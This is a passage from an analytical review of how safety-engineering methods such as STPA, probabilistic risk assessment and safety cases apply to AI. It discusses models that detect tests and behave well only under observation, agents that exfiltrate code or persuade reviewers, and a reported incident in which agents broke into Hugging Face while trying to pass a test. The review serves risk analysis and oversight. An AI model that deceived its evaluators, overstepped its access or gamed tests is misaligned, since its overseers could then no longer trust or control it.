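| Are the methods carried out? | No, mostly a checklist of terms | Partly, as recommended management practices | Explained more than applied |
| Are assumptions checked for AI? | Partly | Partly | Partly, and in more detail |
| Are conflicts resolved? | No | Mostly not discussed | Described but left open |
| Do conclusions change? | Mainly the standard for judging research | Yes, organizational accidents become a separate danger | Yes, the aim becomes reducing risk, not "solving" alignment |

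These works therefore partly combine the fields, most successfully when they discuss organizations. Their account of dangerous goals inside a single model would change little without its engineering terms.

### Safety as a property of outputs

The charge of borrowed vocabulary extends beyond Hendrycks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. That report defines the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, and a "system" as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. This definition of a system leaves out the people who use it.

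Dobbe objects that the choice of boundary limits the remedies people will consider. If the system is defined as ending at the content filter, training the staff who use the system or banning one of its uses does not count as making it safer. The international report also includes a good definition of system safety, which covers organizational structures and human factors, but omits the idea from its executive summary. The term clearly has little effect on the report's conclusions. Yet the 2022 guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika, who is one of the report's many authors, calls safety an emergent property of a sociotechnical system.

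Dobbe also criticizes how the report assigns responsibility. The report warns that malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe replies that ordinary users can't be expected to spot malfunctions, and that the harm is foreseeable once developers know about them. Calling the harm unintended may shift responsibility from the company that could fix the problem to the user who relied on its product.

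Dobbe's most ambitious claim is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Engineers first decide what would be unsafe in a particular setting and then work out what each component must do. A general-purpose model has no particular setting, so its developers cannot derive these requirements. Dobbe concludes that building a simpler, narrower model would be better for many safety-critical uses.

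This argument is strongest when the harm depends on how people use an answer. For example, a wrong drug dose may be fatal in a hospital but is harmless in a novel. The argument is weaker for the dangers that most concern Hendrycks, because working instructions for a pandemic pathogen are dangerous in almost any setting. Generality also doesn't always prevent certification. Regulators approve aircraft designs that will fly thousands of routes, provided pilots stay within limits on weight, speed and altitude. An AI developer could make a similar case for a general-purpose model if it could state and enforce the model's limits.

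### What a safety claim promises

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a more political version of the charge. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing the established meanings of safety terms with weaker ones. Their main concern is military AI. An official who reads that a weapon system has a "safety case" may wrongly assume that it meets the usual defense standards.

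They begin with the risk society is willing to accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks but let the public and its representatives decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

Engineers can turn such a limit into a requirement for a specific component. Suppose a tank would burst once a year without a relief valve, and regulators accept one burst in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, or 0.02% of the time. Under the Safety Integrity Levels that Khlaaf and West describe, this is level 3, which covers failure rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. Each of the four levels spans one step on the scale of nines, but here engineers know how many nines they need because someone has already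 decided what risk is acceptable.

A safety case is supposed to come after that decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West criticize Google DeepMind for describing a target that it sets on the basis of a safety case, because a safety case should show that a system meets an existing target. They also object to safety cases for claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", when nobody has specified what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it has to be.

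Hendrycks's textbook partly avoids this criticism because it sets a numerical target of 0.01% per century, or about one in a million per year. If the catastrophe were extinction, each person's yearly chance of dying from it would be a hundredth of Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. People may want a much lower limit for an event that kills everyone at once, so the comparison doesn't show that the target is strict enough. Khlaaf and West's complaint about who decides also still applies, because an author proposed this number and no public process has adopted it.

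Parts of their argument apply less well to Hendrycks. They accuse advocates of AI safety of using existential risk and a supposed arms race with China to justify rapid adoption, whereas he and his co-authors list an AI race among the main dangers. In April 2025, they also dismissed concerns about a model's autonomy as speculative. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. A rule that analysts may consider only well-documented dangers would have excluded that possibility shortly before it happened.

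### Components that know they are being tested

Some alignment researchers doubt that the borrowed methods can work even if everyone uses the terms correctly. They argue that engineers learned to make aircraft safe by investigating crashes, and that safety methods assume that components do not try to defeat them. Neither condition would hold in a treacherous turn, because the AI would behave well in tests and its first serious failure could be permanent.

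Hendrycks and Mazeika mention Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during testing. A thousand clean results on the official test would have taught an inspector nothing about the car's emissions on the road. Similarly, suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model is deceptive, and that both honest and deceptive models always pass a certain test. After a thousand passes, the chance that the model is deceptive is still 10%. A thousand successful tests of a valve would be much better evidence that it works, because a valve cannot behave differently for an inspector.

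This objection is strongest against methods that rely on failure rates. Nines of reliability are little use to a developer if a model fails only when it expects to succeed at taking control. Incident reports are also less useful if early incidents look nothing like the eventual catastrophe. But engineers can analyze some hazards before any accident, by starting with a loss and working out what could lead to it. They can also ask what would happen if a component deceived its operators. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road, where the cars did not detect the test.

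A capable AI might recognize far more kinds of test than a car can. Systems methods don't solve that problem, but they can help managers avoid relying on a test that a deceptive model would pass. For example, a manager could refuse to give a model access to critical computers unless she had other evidence of its goals. The alignment researchers' objection is therefore a good reason to change which methods people borrow and how much they trust the results, but it doesn't rule out borrowing.

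### When AI safety becomes a branch of engineering

Borrowing can also go too far. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two claims. The modest claim is that AI developers can learn from safety engineering. The stronger claim, which they call the Engineering Conception, is that research belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI.

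Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude several kinds of work meant to prevent harm from AI. Their examples include philosophical work on what alignment means, estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI, theoretical arguments that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. They prefer to define AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including social harms such as bias. They think the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect which projects get funding and which experts governments consult.

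Hendrycks's textbook seems to endorse the Engineering Conception when it calls AI safety "a special case" of safety engineering, but it doesn't follow that definition strictly, since it also covers ethics and governance at length. The objection about licensing depends on a narrow idea of engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the view they criticize as treating AI safety as a largely technical field. But Leveson's control structure includes legislators and regulators, so a license would be an ordinary control within it.

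Their point about theoretical work is harder to answer. An argument that AI systems will tend to seek power does not use an engineering method, and nobody could have found that hazard by studying past industrial accidents. Yet such arguments can identify hazards for engineers to analyze. Harding and Kirk-Giannini already count research on badly specified rewards as a form of hazard identification. So engineers have a reason to work with theorists, and they can do so without either field becoming a branch of the other.

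### What STPA found

STPA, Leveson's method for analyzing hazards in advance, needs such an input. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius began with a threat that other researchers had already described: an AI company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness help with its research, and the agent might send the company's secret code to outsiders. Tomek Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety case for this scenario, so Mylius could compare his results with it.

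He first chose a loss, the unauthorized loss of intellectual property, and selected one of 18 hazards for detailed analysis. He reversed the hazard to get a constraint: the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company. He then drew a diagram showing which people and programs could control the agent and what feedback each received. For every control action, he considered the four ways Leveson says control can go wrong. Finally, he looked for the causes of four of the unsafe actions.

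One of those actions was delaying the agent's shutdown after staff had detected an attempt to take data. Managers might want to finish an important project, the security team might lack the authority to overrule them, and both might think closer monitoring was enough. In another case, the agent could persuade a human reviewer to approve harmful work, partly because nobody checked the reviewer's decisions. Mylius also found a command that could fail unnoticed because the system never confirmed that it had worked.

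Hendrycks and Mazeika write in their 2022 guide that productivity pressure can lead teams to ignore troubling signs. Mylius more specifically identifies the decision this pressure might delay, who would have to make it, and what authority they would lack. A company can turn his finding into a rule that lets the security team shut down the agent without the research managers' permission, then test the rule with a drill.

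Mylius's analysis is good evidence that STPA produces more specific results than a list of factors, but weaker evidence that it finds dangers other methods would miss. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be complete, and Mylius says that other systematic methods might reach similar results. He also studied a hypothetical company. In a fairer test, two teams would receive the same information about a real AI company. One would use STPA, the other would hold an ordinary expert workshop, and independent reviewers would compare the hazards they found.

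Mylius cites a pilot at Google as an indication that STPA requires only modest effort. Two engineers working part-time for five months used the method to study the reliability of a service. They found defects that, by Google's account, would probably have led to the prevention of at least four major incidents if discovered earlier. The pilot did not deal with AI deception or existential risk, so a full analysis of an AI developer could take much more work.

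His analysis also begins only after the company has put the agent to work, so it leaves out training, when the agent would acquire any harmful tendencies. It assumes that one of the models monitoring the agent is not capable of scheming. If that assumption were wrong, the company would need to redo part of the analysis, but the assumption is stated explicitly, so others can challenge it.

### Probabilities for unfamiliar failures

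Probabilistic risk assessment, unlike STPA, estimates how likely a loss is. Analysts map the paths from an initial event to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the method to the nuclear and aerospace industries and names the US government's Reactor Safety Study as a landmark. It explains that the classical method assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. Language models used for open-ended tasks fit this assumption poorly, because their reasoning is opaque and they may fail in ways that hide their mistakes.

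*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI. The framework is meant to help assessors search systematically for serious risks instead of choosing a few familiar hazards. It also covers abilities that no earlier system has had, as well as effects on society. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers the framework robust enough for other kinds of risk modeling to build on.

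Unlike the 2022 risk equation, the method gives a separate estimate for each step. Suppose a catastrophe would require someone to steal a model, remove its safeguards and then use it successfully, and one analyst gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened. The overall probability is then 0.1%. If another analyst puts it at 1%, the two can compare their estimates and see where they disagree. If they disagree about the safeguards, they might pay for an independent test of them instead of arguing about catastrophe in general.

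But the result can look more precise than it is. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%. The calculation also assigns zero probability to any path that nobody thought of. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply small probabilities of component failure and then ignore the risk, which gives them a false sense of control. For existential risk, such an assessment is more useful for choosing what to investigate next than for showing that a system is safe enough.

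### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case brings the results of such methods together in one argument. Mylius shows how a developer could build one from STPA. The main claim is that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and it depends on claims that the developer has prevented each unacceptable loss. Preventing these losses depends on controlling the hazards, which requires dealing with each unsafe control action and its causes. The whole argument rests on evidence that the safeguards work.

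This structure helps a company respond when something changes. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that agents can't reach the internet because they can access only a service that supplies software packages. If staff then discover that agents have taken over the service, they can find every claim that relied on it. Under a strict rule, they would have to replace the evidence for those claims before continuing. Staff couldn't identify the failed claims from a general promise to use defense in depth.

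In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs continue. The safety argument would then come before release, when stopping may still prevent a dangerous model from acquiring new abilities. The proposal also partly answers Dobbe's objection to general-purpose AI, because a company knows which computers it is training the model on and what those computers can reach, even if it doesn't know where people will eventually use the model. But the model changes during training, so evidence from an earlier version may no longer apply. The developer would need to update the safety case at planned checkpoints and whenever an incident contradicted one of its assumptions.

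Companies may not be able to make a convincing safety case. Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and argued in January 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases. They would need very strong security and a way to deal with models that might be scheming against them. A strict rule would require companies to stop training if they could not make such a case. If managers can accept a weaker case whenever they fall behind a competitor, the rule will add paperwork but provide little protection.

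Safety cases can also encourage people to argue for what they already believe. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Khlaaf and West point out that modern safety cases can include "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might be wrong. For a training run, one defeater might be that the model recognizes when it is being tested. Reviewers could require an answer to it before the run continued, but they would need access to the evidence, the authority to reject the case, and a limit on acceptable risk set by someone other than the company.
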